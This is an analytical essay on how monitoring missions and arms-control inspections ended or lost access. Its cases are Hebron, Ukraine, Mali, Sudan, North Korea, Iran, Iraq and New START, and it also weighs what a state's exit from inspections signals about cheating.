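Israel and the Palestinians both had to agree each time the Hebron mission's mandate came up for renewal, which by 2019 was every six months. On 28 January that year Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, announced that he wouldn't extend it, and it lapsed on 31 January. He accused the mission of acting against Israel, but he didn't have to prove this to end the mandate.

Two events in the previous year could each explain the decision. Israeli media had reported that one observer slapped a settler's child and that another slashed a car's tyres. Then, in December 2018, the newspaper Haaretz described a leaked report in which the mission drew on 20 years of observations to accuse Israel of regularly breaching international law. Even an honest government might have acted over the misconduct, but the report would have given a guilty one a reason to act. Israel could have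 had those observers replaced, which suggests that the misconduct wasn't the whole reason. Netanyahu also faced an election in April, and settlers had campaigned against the mission.

Hebron is a poor example of monitors leaving because peace has already failed. There was no new war when the mission ended in January 2019, and the 1997 division of the city stayed in place. No collapse followed the exit either, so the main loss was a record made by observers whom both sides had formally accepted. That acceptance made it harder for either side to dismiss their findings as a campaign by outsiders. UN humanitarian staff and human rights groups went on documenting violence in the city, and they publish their findings, which the mission normally didn't.

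### Ukraine

The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), a body of 57 states that includes Russia, Ukraine and the United States, sent monitors to Ukraine in March 2014, after Russia had seized Crimea. The OSCE makes such decisions by consensus, so any member could end the mission by refusing to extend it, as Russia eventually did. By its own account, Russia was neither the host nor a monitored party, since the monitors worked only on Ukrainian territory and Russia denied being a party to the war in eastern Ukraine.

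The OSCE mission in Ukraine had hundreds of monitors, who watched the front line with patrols, cameras and drones, and it published a report nearly every day. Russian-backed forces often blocked the patrols. A smaller OSCE mission watched two checkpoints on the Russian side of the border until the end of September 2021, when it closed because Russia had refused to extend it. Although this was before the full-scale war, the smaller mission had seen so little of the border that its closure can't have hidden much.

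Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, and the OSCE evacuated its international staff over the following days. The mission's mandate expired on 31 March because Russia blocked the consensus needed to extend it, and the OSCE began to close the mission in late April. Since the monitors had left because of the invasion, weeks before Russia used its veto, this is the strongest case for the rival explanation that war, rather than the veto, ended the monitoring.

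The veto prevented the OSCE from sending the monitors back under the same mandate, for example to parts of Ukraine away from the fighting. It also left local staff exposed. In April Russian-backed authorities in Donetsk and Luhansk detained several Ukrainians who had worked for the mission, and that September a court in Luhansk sentenced two of them to 13 years in prison. Agreements on a mission's status should state that their protections for local employees continue after the mission closes. The Sri Lankan agreement was to remain in force only as long as the mission did.

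The daily counts of ceasefire violations and of heavy weapons near the front line stopped. UN human rights monitors, who had their own mandate, continued to count civilian casualties, though with little access to occupied areas. The OSCE also sent experts to investigate war crimes under its Moscow Mechanism, which a group of members can start without consensus, so Russia couldn't stop them. The experts reported occasionally and couldn't replace a permanent presence.

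### Mali and Sudan

Two UN missions closed at the host government's request in 2023, and the closure contributed to fighting in Mali but did not cause the war in Sudan. Mali's foreign minister asked on 16 June for the peacekeepers to leave without delay. Security Council resolution 2690 ended their mandate on 30 June and gave them until 31 December to withdraw. In August, as the peacekeepers handed over their bases, the army and former rebels who had signed a peace agreement in 2015 began fighting over who would occupy them. The agreement was already in trouble, but the departure gave the two sides bases to fight over. Mali also lost the mission's regular reports on human rights abuses, including those by its own army. In Sudan, the war began in April 2023, seven months before the government asked the UN's political mission to leave. Security Council resolution 2715, adopted on 1 December,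 ended that mission two days later. Some investigation of abuses in Sudan continued because the UN Human Rights Council had set up a separate fact-finding mission in October, which the government could keep out of the country but could not close.

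## North Korea and Iran, and whether an ended inspection is a useful warning

Supporters of a right to end inspections argue that an open departure at least alerts other governments. North Korea and Iran are a good test of this argument because both have cut back nuclear inspections several times, and other governments usually knew about each cut within days.

### What a state under safeguards may refuse

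A state under safeguards may reject particular inspectors and may end any voluntary cooperation. Iran signed the Additional Protocol in 2003 but never ratified it, so the wider access it gave inspectors under the protocol was voluntary. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes another voluntary arrangement, in which states send the IAEA extra data, for example on their trade in uranium ore concentrate. States can stop sending this data without breaking any rule.

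A state may not refuse routine inspections of the material it has declared, or remove the agency's seals and cameras on its own. If the agency wants to see more than routine inspections allow, it can ask for a "special inspection". The two sides consult first, but if the Board of Governors decides that access is essential and urgent, the state has to grant it.

A state can lawfully end all its inspections on its own only by leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty under Article X. As under START and the ABM Treaty, it must cite "extraordinary events", and Article X requires these to relate to the treaty's subject. It must give three months' notice to every other member and to the Security Council. Nobody can reject the notice, but the inspectors keep their rights until the three months end.

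### North Korea

North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, but its safeguards agreement took effect only in April 1992, according to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards*. Laura Rockwood, a former IAEA lawyer who helped negotiate the agreement, told NK News that inspectors soon caught the country under-reporting its reprocessing, the chemical work that extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel. The agency asked for special inspections of two undeclared sites. It had never used this power before, according to the International Peace Institute (2010). The agency's Board backed the request on 25 February 1993, and 15 days later North Korea gave notice that it was leaving the treaty.

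Opponents of exit rights predict this timing, but the notice period did give other governments time to respond. The Board found North Korea in breach on 1 April, and on 11 May the Security Council called on it to comply. On 11 June, a day before the withdrawal would have taken effect, American negotiators persuaded North Korea to suspend it and accept normal inspections of seven declared sites. But North Korea still kept inspectors out of the two sites that had started the dispute.

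The two sides also disagreed about what North Korea had suspended. Under the Western interpretation, North Korea was still a member with all a member's duties. North Korea claimed it had already left and was only suspending the effect of leaving while it talked to the United States, as WISE International explains.

The disputes over access continued, and by March 1994 the agency had withdrawn its inspectors. In May, North Korea began unloading fuel from its reactor at Yongbyon. That destroyed the best physical record of how long the fuel had been in the reactor, and therefore how much plutonium it might have made earlier. In October, North Korea agreed with the United States to freeze the reactor in return for energy aid, and inspectors stayed to monitor the freeze.

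The deal broke down in late 2002, after Washington accused North Korea of running a secret uranium programme. That December, North Korea asked the agency to remove its seals and cameras, and warned that it would otherwise act alone. The Director General replied that this "would not be in compliance with the requirements of the safeguards agreement" (IAEA, 2002). Later that month, North Korean officials cut the seals, covered the cameras and turned them to the wall. Inspectors stood and watched, according to Yousry Abushady, who ran safeguards in North Korea for the IAEA. The inspectors had left the country by the end of the month.

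On 10 January 2003 North Korea announced that it was leaving the treaty the next day. According to the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Chronology*, it argued that it had already served all but one day of the notice period in 1993. If it needed to give new notice, it remained a member until April. The other members have never settled the question. For years, the chairs of their meetings held on to North Korea's nameplate so that nobody had to decide whether to display it.

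A sentence in Article X saying that a suspended notice lapses would have removed this argument. It would probably not have kept the inspectors in the country, because North Korea had expelled them before it said it was leaving the treaty.

North Korea tested a nuclear bomb on 9 October 2006. Inspectors returned in July 2007, under another deal, to check that it had shut down Yongbyon. In April 2009 the Security Council condemned a North Korean rocket launch, and North Korea responded the next day by ending all cooperation. The inspectors left within days, and North Korea tested a second bomb on 25 May. The agency has had no inspectors there since.

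### Iran's smaller steps

Iran has reduced access mostly in stages, and for years regular inspections continued after each reduction. In February 2006 the IAEA's Board reported Iran to the Security Council for not cooperating with an investigation into undeclared nuclear work. Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol within days. It agreed to apply the protocol again under the 2015 nuclear deal, which also gave inspectors extra cameras and daily access to some sites in exchange for relief from sanctions. The United States left that deal in 2018 and reimposed its own sanctions.

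In February 2021, Iran stopped applying the protocol and the deal's extra monitoring, under a law that parliament passed after a leading nuclear scientist was killed. Some cameras went on recording, but Iran kept the recordings. Most of this was lawful under its safeguards agreement, even though Iran had promised more in the nuclear deal. Iran also stopped applying a rule requiring it to report a new nuclear facility as soon as it decides to build one, and the agency maintains that no state can drop that rule on its own.

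Iran bargained with what remained of the monitoring. In September 2021 Western governments dropped a planned rebuke after Iran agreed to prolong some monitoring and invited the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, to Tehran, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *France Says IAEA Governors Must Help Send Strong Message to Iran*. Two months later Grossi returned and told the Board his talks had been "inconclusive". Iran had gained a delay by agreeing not to reduce access further for a while, much as opponents of exit rights fear.

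In June 2022, as the Board voted to censure it, Iran began removing 27 of the cameras it had accepted under the deal. In September 2023 it barred several inspectors, about a third of the most experienced group assigned to the country. Iran had the right to bar them, but the agency lost much of its expertise at once. Inspectors still visited the main enrichment plants regularly, and Grossi toured two of them in November 2024.

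The sudden break came in June 2025. On the 12th, the Board found Iran in breach for failing to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites. Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan the same day, and inspectors were due there on the 13th, according to Libnanews' *Iran* (2026). Israel began bombing Iran on the 13th, soon joined by the United States, so the visit never took place. The agency still doesn't know exactly where the plant is.

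Iran's parliament then passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency, and the president put it into effect on 2 July. Iran cited safety and the agency's failure to condemn the attacks, as Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026) reports.

The safeguards agreement has no clause that allows this. Iran's ambassador to the agency, Reza Najafi, has since argued that safe access to the bombed sites is "materially impossible", according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). The Vienna Convention lets a state suspend a treaty in some cases when it temporarily can't carry it out. That might cover a collapsed tunnel, but it wouldn't excuse Iran from reporting how much uranium it has left. Condemning the strikes also has no bearing on whether inspectors can physically enter the sites.

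### Access in late 2026

Some inspections resumed in the autumn of 2025, at sites that the attacks hadn't damaged. However, a spokesman said in ABNA's *Grossi* that the new law required the government to decide with Iran's Supreme National Security Council whether to grant each inspection request.

Iran's second war with the United States and Israel began on 28 February 2026. In June, Washington and Tehran signed a 14-point memorandum on ending it. Grossi announced that inspections would go ahead, but Tehran insisted that the key sites would stay closed until a final deal, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA says US-Iran deal gives inspectors access to Iran*. Inspectors visited the Bushehr power reactor in September but have had no access to other facilities, Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports.

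At an IAEA meeting on 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" over the bombed sites, which inspectors had not entered since June 2025 (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). Ten days later Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, replied that the agency could not demand inspections while refusing to condemn attacks on the facilities (Times of Israel, *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes*, 2026).

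The main worry is Iran's enriched uranium. The agency estimates that before the first attacks Iran had 440.9 kg enriched to up to 60%, close to the roughly 90% used in weapons. The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* notes that this would be enough for ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. The agency believes that more than 200 kg is still at one site, but it has not been able to check for 17 months. It can't rule out that Iran has diverted some to weapons, though this isn't evidence of diversion. Grossi said in October that he saw no sign that Iran had tried to repair or rebuild its damaged facilities, Asharq Al-Awsat reported in November.

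Iran hasn't given notice under Article X. In March, lawmakers introduced a bill to leave the treaty, and they introduced another after the Board reported Iran to the Security Council in September. On 23 November, the head of parliament's security committee said parliament would urgently pass such a bill once the leadership decided to leave. The Guardian Council, which reviews Iranian legislation, would also have to approve it, according to The Indian Express' *Iranian politicians push for nuclear treaty exit* (2026).

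### How much suspicion an exit should raise

An example with invented numbers shows how much other governments can learn from an exit alone. Suppose 10% of states under inspection are cheating, and half of the cheaters and 5% of the honest states end inspections. Out of 1,000 states, 50 of the 100 cheaters and 45 of the 900 honest states would leave. The probability that a state is cheating would therefore rise from 10% to 50/95, or about 53%, once it leaves.

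Now suppose that 20% of honest states leave for political reasons, such as a quarrel over sanctions. That makes 180 honest departures, and the probability that a departing state has a secret bomb programme falls to 50/230, or about 22%. This is still more than double the probability before the exit. It would justify much closer satellite surveillance, but it would be a poor basis for an attack, since nearly four in five of the states that leave are honest.

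The result also depends on what governments knew beforehand. If other evidence already put the chance of cheating at 40%, an exit would raise it to about 87% when few honest states leave, and to about 63% when many do. North Korea was in this position in 1993 because inspectors had caught it giving false figures.

Continued access is only mildly reassuring, since half the cheaters stay. In the first version of the example, a state that stays has about a 5.5% chance of cheating, down from 10%.

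There are too few cases to estimate well how often cheating and honest governments end inspections. Iraq obstructed inspectors for years without having the stockpiles they were looking for, which suggests that governments may shut inspectors out for reasons other than hiding weapons. The rates also change with circumstances. If another country has just bombed the inspected sites, an honest government may be as likely to bar inspectors as a cheating one, in which case ending the inspection is not evidence either way.

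Iran's decision in July 2025 comes close to that. A government that tells inspectors where its remaining uranium is may worry that the information will reach whoever chooses the next targets. The unexplained traces and the 60% enrichment, both of which the agency knew about before it lost access, are much stronger grounds for suspecting Iran than the loss of access itself. But the loss still matters, because other governments would now be less likely to notice if Iran decided to build a bomb.

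Small reductions in inspectors' access are harder to interpret than a full exit. A state that bars a few inspectors may be hiding something, responding to an insult or seeking leverage for negotiations. Iran announced several of its cuts as retaliation for particular Western decisions, and it would have had reason to retaliate whether or not it was cheating.

### Warnings received and warnings acted on

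Other governments didn't lack warning in these cases, but their response was often slow.

| Step | Access lost | Outside response | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea, March 1993 | Notice of full exit; two suspect sites stay closed | Board finds a breach; Security Council calls for compliance | 20 days; 60 days |
| North Korea, December 2002 | All seals, cameras and inspectors | Board reports it to the Council; Council sanctions after the first bomb test | Six weeks; nearly four years |
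| North Korea, April 2009 | Inspectors at Yongbyon | New Council sanctions after the second test | Two months |
| Iran, February 2006 | Additional Protocol visits | Council demands; Council sanctions | Almost six months; over ten months |
| Iran, February 2021 | Additional Protocol visits, extra monitoring, camera recordings | Board censure over the uranium traces | 15 months |
| Iran, June 2022 | 27 cameras | Another censure over the traces | Five months |
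| Iran, September 2023 | Several of the most experienced inspectors | Board asks Iran to readmit them | Almost nine months |
| Iran, July 2025 | All inspections at first, and the bombed sites ever since | European governments start restoring UN sanctions; Board reports Iran to the Council | Eight weeks; 14 months |

The table makes the response look more direct than it was. The sanctions on North Korea in 2006 and 2009 punished nuclear tests, not the expulsion of inspectors. The two censures of Iran in 2022 were about an older dispute. Governments had also begun to act before some of the exits, most obviously when Israel and the United States bombed Iran.

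North Korea's exit in 2002 is the clearest case of a warning that governments received but didn't act on effectively. Its officials removed the seals in front of the inspectors, the agency told its members at once, and the suspicion turned out to be right. The Board reported the matter to the Security Council in February 2003, but the Council took no action. China opposed sanctions, the United States was about to invade Iraq, and a war with North Korea would have endangered millions in and around Seoul. Regional talks began that August. Governments may have judged that they had no good response, in which case an earlier warning would have helped little.

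This weakens the argument that a lawful exit is valuable because it is public. It also weakens the case for longer notice, since three more months would have added little to a delay of nearly four years. But events in the spring of 1993 show that notice can help when one capable government is ready to negotiate before the deadline.

Legal duties to respond haven't prevented delay either. The IAEA's statute provides that the Board "shall report" a breach to the Security Council. ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026) recounts that the Board found Iran in breach in June 2025, then put off the report three times. In September 2026 it voted to report Iran, by 23 to 3 with 8 abstentions. Russia and China voted against, and both can veto any sanctions in the Council. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called the move "an exercise in futility" in Khaleej Times' *IAEA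 board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026).

Koch and colleagues advise governments to identify the most likely violations in advance and decide how they would respond to each. They concede that a government may not want to be seen preparing for its partner to cheat, but they think the preparation would deter cheating. Planning would shorten the delay when governments are undecided, but it would do less when they disagree about whether to act at all, as they have over Iran.

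### Making withdrawal costlier

After North Korea left, several governments and experts proposed ways to discourage withdrawal under Article X. In resolution 1887, adopted in 2009, the Security Council committed to addressing any notice of withdrawal without delay and affirmed that a departing state remains responsible for earlier violations. It also encouraged countries that export nuclear equipment to insist that a buyer who leaves return the equipment or keep it under safeguards.

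Pierre Goldschmidt, a former head of safeguards at the IAEA, proposed that the Council go further and decide in advance that a state which leaves the treaty after breaking its safeguards agreement must still admit inspectors. That would remove much of the benefit of leaving, and governments would agree on the rule before they knew whose ally was involved. But the Council would still have to enforce it.

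North Korea's history suggests that a duty to accept inspections may achieve little alone, even if it survives withdrawal from the treaty. In 1977, before it joined the treaty, North Korea accepted separate safeguards on two research facilities. Agreements of that type don't depend on treaty membership, so this one arguably outlived the withdrawal, but it didn't get inspectors back in. Taking back equipment also has limits, since a state like Iran can build its own centrifuges.

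A heavier penalty for leaving could still make an exit more informative. In the earlier example, 20% of honest states and 50% of cheaters leave. If the penalty cut those shares to 5% and 40%, the chance that a departing state is cheating would rise from 22% to about 47%. More cheaters would also stay under inspection, where inspectors might catch them. But if the penalty mainly discouraged cheaters from leaving, an exit would become a weaker warning.

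The larger problem is that a state can block inspections without leaving the treaty, and so avoid any penalty for withdrawal. Iran has kept inspectors out of its most important sites for 17 months while remaining in the treaty. A rule that penalized only formal withdrawal would give other governments a reason to do the same. The penalty would therefore have to apply when inspectors lose access, whether or not the state has announced that it is leaving.

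The 2015 nuclear deal came close to providing this. Any remaining party could complain of serious non-performance, and the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany used the mechanism on 28 August 2025, after offering to delay it if Iran restored access and resumed talks. Russia and China objected but could not veto the sanctions, which returned a month later without reopening the bombed sites to inspectors.

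Iran had less to lose by then, because it was already under heavy American sanctions and had just been through a war. Ebrahim Rezaei, the spokesman for parliament's security committee, complained in Tehran Times' *Iranian lawmakers push bill to exit NPT* that the treaty "has brought us no benefit". He had an interest in exaggerating, but a state that gets little from membership won't much fear losing it. Restoring some benefits, such as trade and a credible promise not to attack inspected sites, might do more to bring inspectors back than another penalty.

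## Iraq and New START, where the rules gave no right to stop

North Korea and Iran could lawfully end inspections by leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Iraq had no such option after the 1991 Gulf War, because the Security Council had imposed the inspections and only the Council could end them. Under New START, the 2010 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, Russia and the United States could each withdraw on three months' notice, but neither could stay in the treaty and refuse all inspections. Inspectors still lost access both in Iraq and under New START.

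### Iraq: inspections as a term of the ceasefire

Resolution 687, which the Council adopted in April 1991, set the terms for ending the war. Iraq had to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its missiles with a range of more than 150 kilometres and all work on nuclear weapons. A new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), would check most of this, and the IAEA would deal with the nuclear programme. A ban on Iraqi oil exports would stay in place until the Council agreed that Iraq had finished disarming. Iraq, which had just lost the war, accepted within days.

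Few inspectors have had such wide powers. They could go anywhere without delay, copy any record, take samples and fly their own aircraft over the country. They needed no evidence to choose a site, and there was no limit on the number of visits. In October 1991, resolution 715 added long-term monitoring with no end date, though Iraq refused to accept it for two years.

Iraq cheated from the start, declaring some of its weapons and hiding others. In the summer of 1991 it secretly destroyed many of the hidden ones, although Resolution 687 required inspectors to supervise any destruction. Iraq later couldn't produce the records to prove what it had done.

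Iraq also blocked inspectors repeatedly:

| Iraq's refusal | Pressure on Iraq | Result |
|---|---|---|
| September 1991: guards hold 44 inspectors in a Baghdad car park after they find nuclear documents | Council demands and American threats | Iraq lets them go, with the documents, after four days |
| July 1992: Iraq keeps a team out of the agriculture ministry | Threats of air strikes | A different team enters after about three weeks and finds nothing |
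| January 1993: Iraq bars the inspectors' aircraft | American, British and French strikes | Flights resume within days |
| Autumn 1997: Iraq expels the American inspectors | Military build-up and Russian mediation | They return on 21 November |
| January 1998: Iraq closes presidential sites | Military build-up and a visit by the UN Secretary-General, Kofi Annan | Iraq opens eight sites to inspectors accompanied by diplomats |
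| October 1998: Iraq ends all cooperation with UNSCOM | American bombers on their way | Iraq promises on 14 November to cooperate |

Iraq usually gave way when it expected an attack, but even a successful threat might achieve little. The 1992 dispute lasted three weeks, which gave Iraq enough time to empty a building.

Even so, the inspections achieved a great deal. By its own count, UNSCOM supervised the destruction of 48 long-range missiles, more than 38,000 chemical munitions and 690 tonnes of chemical agents. The IAEA had removed all known weapons-usable uranium by early 1994.

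Iraq's biological programme is the best evidence that long access matters. Iraq denied for four years that it had produced biological weapons. UNSCOM traced imports of bacterial growth medium and found that Iraq had bought far more than its hospitals could use. In July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had made biological agents. After Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected that August, it also admitted putting them into weapons and handed over a huge collection of documents. Inspectors demolished the main production plant the next year. If Iraq had had the right to end the inspections, it would have had strong reason to do so in 1994, before it had admitted any of this.

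### How the inspectors lost access in 1998

In August 1998 Iraq stopped inspections of new sites but allowed monitoring to continue at known ones. On 31 October it ended the monitoring too, but two weeks later it promised full cooperation to avoid an attack. UNSCOM's head, Richard Butler, reported on 15 December that Iraq hadn't kept its promise. His staff left the next day on American advice, hours before the United States and Britain began four days of bombing.

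The UN withdrew its inspectors from Iraq that December because of the coming attack, though people often say Iraq expelled them. Iraq refused to let them back in afterwards. Something similar happened in Iran in 2025. In both countries, the government's main reason to admit inspectors was to avoid being bombed, and the bombing removed that reason.

Sanctions were the only remaining means of pressure on Iraq, and they had become less effective. Since late 1996 the UN had let Iraq sell oil to buy food and medicine, and Iraq also smuggled oil. In March 1997 the American secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, said she disagreed with governments that wanted to lift sanctions once Iraq met its obligations on weapons. Iraq could reasonably doubt that admitting inspectors would ever end the sanctions, since the United States could veto any Council decision to lift them.

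In December 1999 the Council replaced UNSCOM with a new body, UNMOVIC, and offered to suspend sanctions if Iraq cooperated. Iraq refused, but from 2000 it let the IAEA visit once a year to check its remaining declared nuclear material under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Iraq therefore allowed the inspections it could lawfully have ended by leaving the treaty, while refusing those it had no right to end. This is weak evidence in favor of exit rights, because the annual visits covered a small stock of sealed material and threatened nothing Iraq cared about.

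Iraq agreed to readmit UN weapons inspectors in September 2002, when the United States was preparing to invade. In November, Security Council resolution 1441 gave Iraq a "final opportunity" to comply and removed the special rules for presidential sites. Inspections resumed on 27 November, almost four years after they had stopped.

UNMOVIC carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites in less than four months. It found no stockpiles of banned weapons, though it supervised the destruction of about 70 missiles that exceeded the permitted range. On 7 March 2003 the IAEA reported no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme, and UNMOVIC's head, Hans Blix, said he needed months to finish the main remaining tasks. The inspectors, who had returned to Iraq because of the threat of war, left on 18 March. The governments that had made the threat invaded two days later without waiting for them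 to finish.

### What Iraq's refusal led others to believe

After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team of more than a thousand people, searched the country for weapons. The group found no stockpiles, according to its final report in 2004. Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons and ended its nuclear weapons programme in 1991. The group did find some chemical munitions from before the Gulf War, and it concluded that Saddam wanted to be able to resume weapons work after sanctions ended.

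In October 2002, American intelligence agencies had judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and had probably stocked between 100 and 500 tonnes of chemical agents. The agencies had relied heavily on UN inspectors for information. A Senate committee later found that after 1998 the agencies had no human source of their own reporting on these weapons from inside Iraq. Analysts filled the gap partly by assuming that, because Iraq's government had lied to inspectors for years and now refused to admit them, it must still have something to hide.

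Iraq endured a heavy penalty for years for shutting out inspectors, even though it didn't have the suspected stockpiles. In theory, such a penalty makes refusal a stronger sign of guilt. But Saddam feared for his safety, and he wanted Iran, which he had fought for most of the 1980s, to think he might still have chemical weapons. Other governments missed this because they thought more about what Iraq would lose by refusing Washington than about Saddam's fear of Iran.

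Iraq was also partly at fault. It had broken resolution 687 by destroying weapons in secret, and its lies before 1995 made its later denials hard to believe. By 2002, it could open every building to inspectors and still fail to account for weapons that no longer existed.

### New START: eighteen visits a year

New START limited each side to 700 deployed missiles and bombers and 1,550 warheads on them. *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty*, an article in the *American Journal of International Law* (2023), lists the treaty's checks. Each side could make 18 inspections a year. The two sides also exchanged data twice a year, gave every missile and bomber a unique identifier, and notified each other when weapons moved.

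The two sides together made 328 inspections before they stopped in March 2020. Nine full years at the maximum of 36 a year would have produced 324, so both used practically their whole quota. Each side admitted inspectors because it wanted to send its own, and neither faced force or sanctions if it refused.

Up to ten of each side's annual visits could include counting the warheads on a missile. According to the U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025), the hosts first declared how many warheads were on each missile at the base. The inspectors then chose one missile and checked its declared number.

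Suppose Russia had secretly put extra warheads on one missile in ten. If inspectors chose missiles at random, a year's ten visits would have a 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%, chance of finding at least one of them. Over three years, the chance would rise to 96%. If only one missile in a hundred carried extra warheads, a year of visits would have only a 10% chance of finding one. The inspections were good at deterring large-scale cheating but could easily miss a small excess.

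### From a pandemic pause to an exemption

The United States and Russia agreed to halt New START inspections in March 2020 because of Covid-19. In June 2022 the United States decided not to renew the pause, and on 8 August it announced that it would send an inspection team. In a statement dated the same day, Russia exempted all its facilities from inspection.

Russia relied on a clause in the treaty's protocol, quoted in dfnc.ru's *Temporary Measures*, that allows the inspected party to make temporary exemptions "in exceptional cases, and for purposes not inconsistent with the Treaty". Russia's *Foreign Ministry statement on the Treaty on Measures for the Further Reduction* (2022) gave two main reasons for using it. The first was that Western countries had closed their airspace to Russian planes and tightened transit visas after the invasion of Ukraine, so Russian inspectors couldn't reach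 American bases as easily as Americans could reach Russian ones. The second was the pandemic, with the United States recording more than 120,000 new cases a day. Russia promised to lift the exemption once the two sides had solved these problems.

Washington replied that the clause was meant for specific conditions at a specific facility, and that Russia hadn't named any. It also said it was ready to host Russian inspectors. The complaint about flights had some merit, since the airspace was closed and the treaty was based on equal access. But travel difficulties are for the treaty's joint commission to resolve, and Russia called off the commission's meeting that November, four days before it was due to start. This time it blamed "the extremely negative situation in Russian-American relations".

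The exemption clause was a weak point in New START. Leaving the treaty took three months, but a party could keep inspectors out the same day by claiming an exemption. Limits on the number of exempt sites and the length of each exemption would have made Russia's claim plainly unlawful. They probably wouldn't have got the inspectors in, since Russia went on to suspend its participation in the treaty in February 2023.

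### The finding and the "suspension"

In January 2023 the State Department told Congress that Russia was violating New START by refusing inspections and failing to hold the commission's meeting. The Arms Control Association reported that a senior official called both breaches "easily remedied". The department had no evidence of a serious build-up. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, it thought Russia had probably been below the warhead limit at the end of 2022, and that any earlier excess had not been militarily significant.

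President Putin announced on 21 February that Russia was suspending its participation, and stressed that it wasn't withdrawing. Russia formally notified the United States a week later and stopped sending data the same day. It promised to respect the treaty's numerical limits and to keep giving notice of missile launches. Putin said Russia would return only if the United States stopped supporting Ukraine and brought France and Britain into arms control talks, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Suspends New START*.

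Washington called the suspension legally invalid. New START has no suspension clause, so Russia needed a ground in general treaty law. It claimed two under the Vienna Convention, accusing the United States of a material breach and arguing that American hostility amounted to a fundamental change of circumstances.

Neither claim is strong. The alleged breach partly concerned American submarines and bombers that Russia thought could be converted back to carrying nuclear weapons. Russia had already been making this complaint for years when it agreed to extend the treaty in 2021. The change in circumstances came largely from Russia's own invasion of Ukraine. Russia also wanted to keep the treaty's limits, which seems inconsistent with the claim that the treaty's whole basis had disappeared.

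Russia had a better practical argument. It claimed that the United States would give Ukraine what its inspectors learned, and that Ukraine would use it to attack the bases. Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2023) calls this a new complaint. Ukrainian drones had struck Engels, a base for Russian nuclear bombers, in December 2022, and an honest government might hesitate to show such a base to its enemy's main arms supplier. The U.S. State Department (2023) answered that inspections posed no threat, because the treaty let both sides protect the sites. The United States already knew where the bases were, and knowing the number of warheads on a missile wouldn't help anyone target them. Russia could have tried to exempt only the bomber bases, but it closed its missile and submarine bases to inspectors as well.

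No court ruled on whether Russia's suspension was valid, and the treaty left each side to judge for itself. Calling the suspension invalid was still useful, because it meant that Russia remained bound by the treaty and that the United States could respond without ending it.

### The American countermeasures

The U.S. State Department's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023) sets out four steps:

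- On 30 March 2023 the United States withheld its twice-yearly data. It published its overall totals in May anyway, in the interest of transparency.
- From 1 June it stopped sending most notifications about the location and status of its missiles and launchers.
- It revoked the visas of Russian inspectors and aircrew and withdrew clearance for their planes.
- It stopped providing telemetry, the technical data that a missile transmits during a test flight.

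Both governments continued to announce missile launches, which an older agreement from 1988 also required.

The United States designed these measures to be reversible, so that Russia could regain the benefits by complying. But Russian inspectors were no longer using the visas it revoked, because Russia had not asked to send an inspection team since February 2020. By 2023, Russia seemed to care more about keeping American inspectors out than about visiting American bases, and the United States had nothing of comparable value to withhold.

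### What satellites could still see

Satellites can photograph silos, submarines in port and bombers on a runway, so each side could still roughly count the other's launchers. The images don't show how many warheads are under a missile's nose cone. In its last declaration, for September 2022, Russia had 1,549 warheads on 540 missiles and bombers, one below the limit. One extra warhead on each of 50 missiles would have put it 49 over, with no visible change to the launchers.

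The treaty had also made satellite pictures easier to interpret. When Russia moved a missile into storage, it had to tell the Americans, who could then check that their own count of Russian missiles had changed. Both sides had promised not to interfere with each other's satellites or hide weapons from them, but that promise expired with the treaty.

American knowledge of Russia's nuclear forces declined fairly slowly, even without inspections and data. In January 2025 the State Department still had high confidence that Russia had not gone far above the treaty's limits during 2024. But it could no longer certify that Russia was complying, and it thought Russia might have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number for part of the year. It conceded that inspections wouldn't have removed all the uncertainty.

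The department also judged that Russia's violations did not threaten American security. In 1988 Senate testimony quoted by Podvig and Woolf, Paul Nitze, who had advised President Reagan on arms control, defended the INF Treaty's checks because they gave a real prospect of detecting any militarily meaningful violation. By that standard the loss was tolerable, at least for a few years, because a few dozen more warheads wouldn't let Russia disarm the United States. A state facing a rival with a short breakout time couldn't safely wait that long.

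### Expiry, and no successor

The parties could not extend New START again after the 2021 extension. In September 2025, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, Putin offered to observe the treaty's limits for a year after it expired if the United States did the same. The offer did not include inspections. Trump called the idea "good" but never formally accepted it, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. By then nearly six of its fifteen years had passed without an inspection.

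The Kremlin said that Russia and the United States discussed New START's expiry in Abu Dhabi that week and agreed that talks should start soon, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). Its spokesman rejected an informal extension. American officials met the Russians again in Geneva on 23 February and planned to meet the Chinese the next day, according to Fakti.bg's *Reuters* (2026). Moscow held that neither side was bound any longer, but said it would keep to the limits as long as the United States did too.

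The talks have stalled over who should take part. The United States wants China to join, and China refuses because its arsenal is much smaller. Russia wants France and Britain included. In August a source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that there was no dialogue with the United States and that Russia saw no point in making more proposals.

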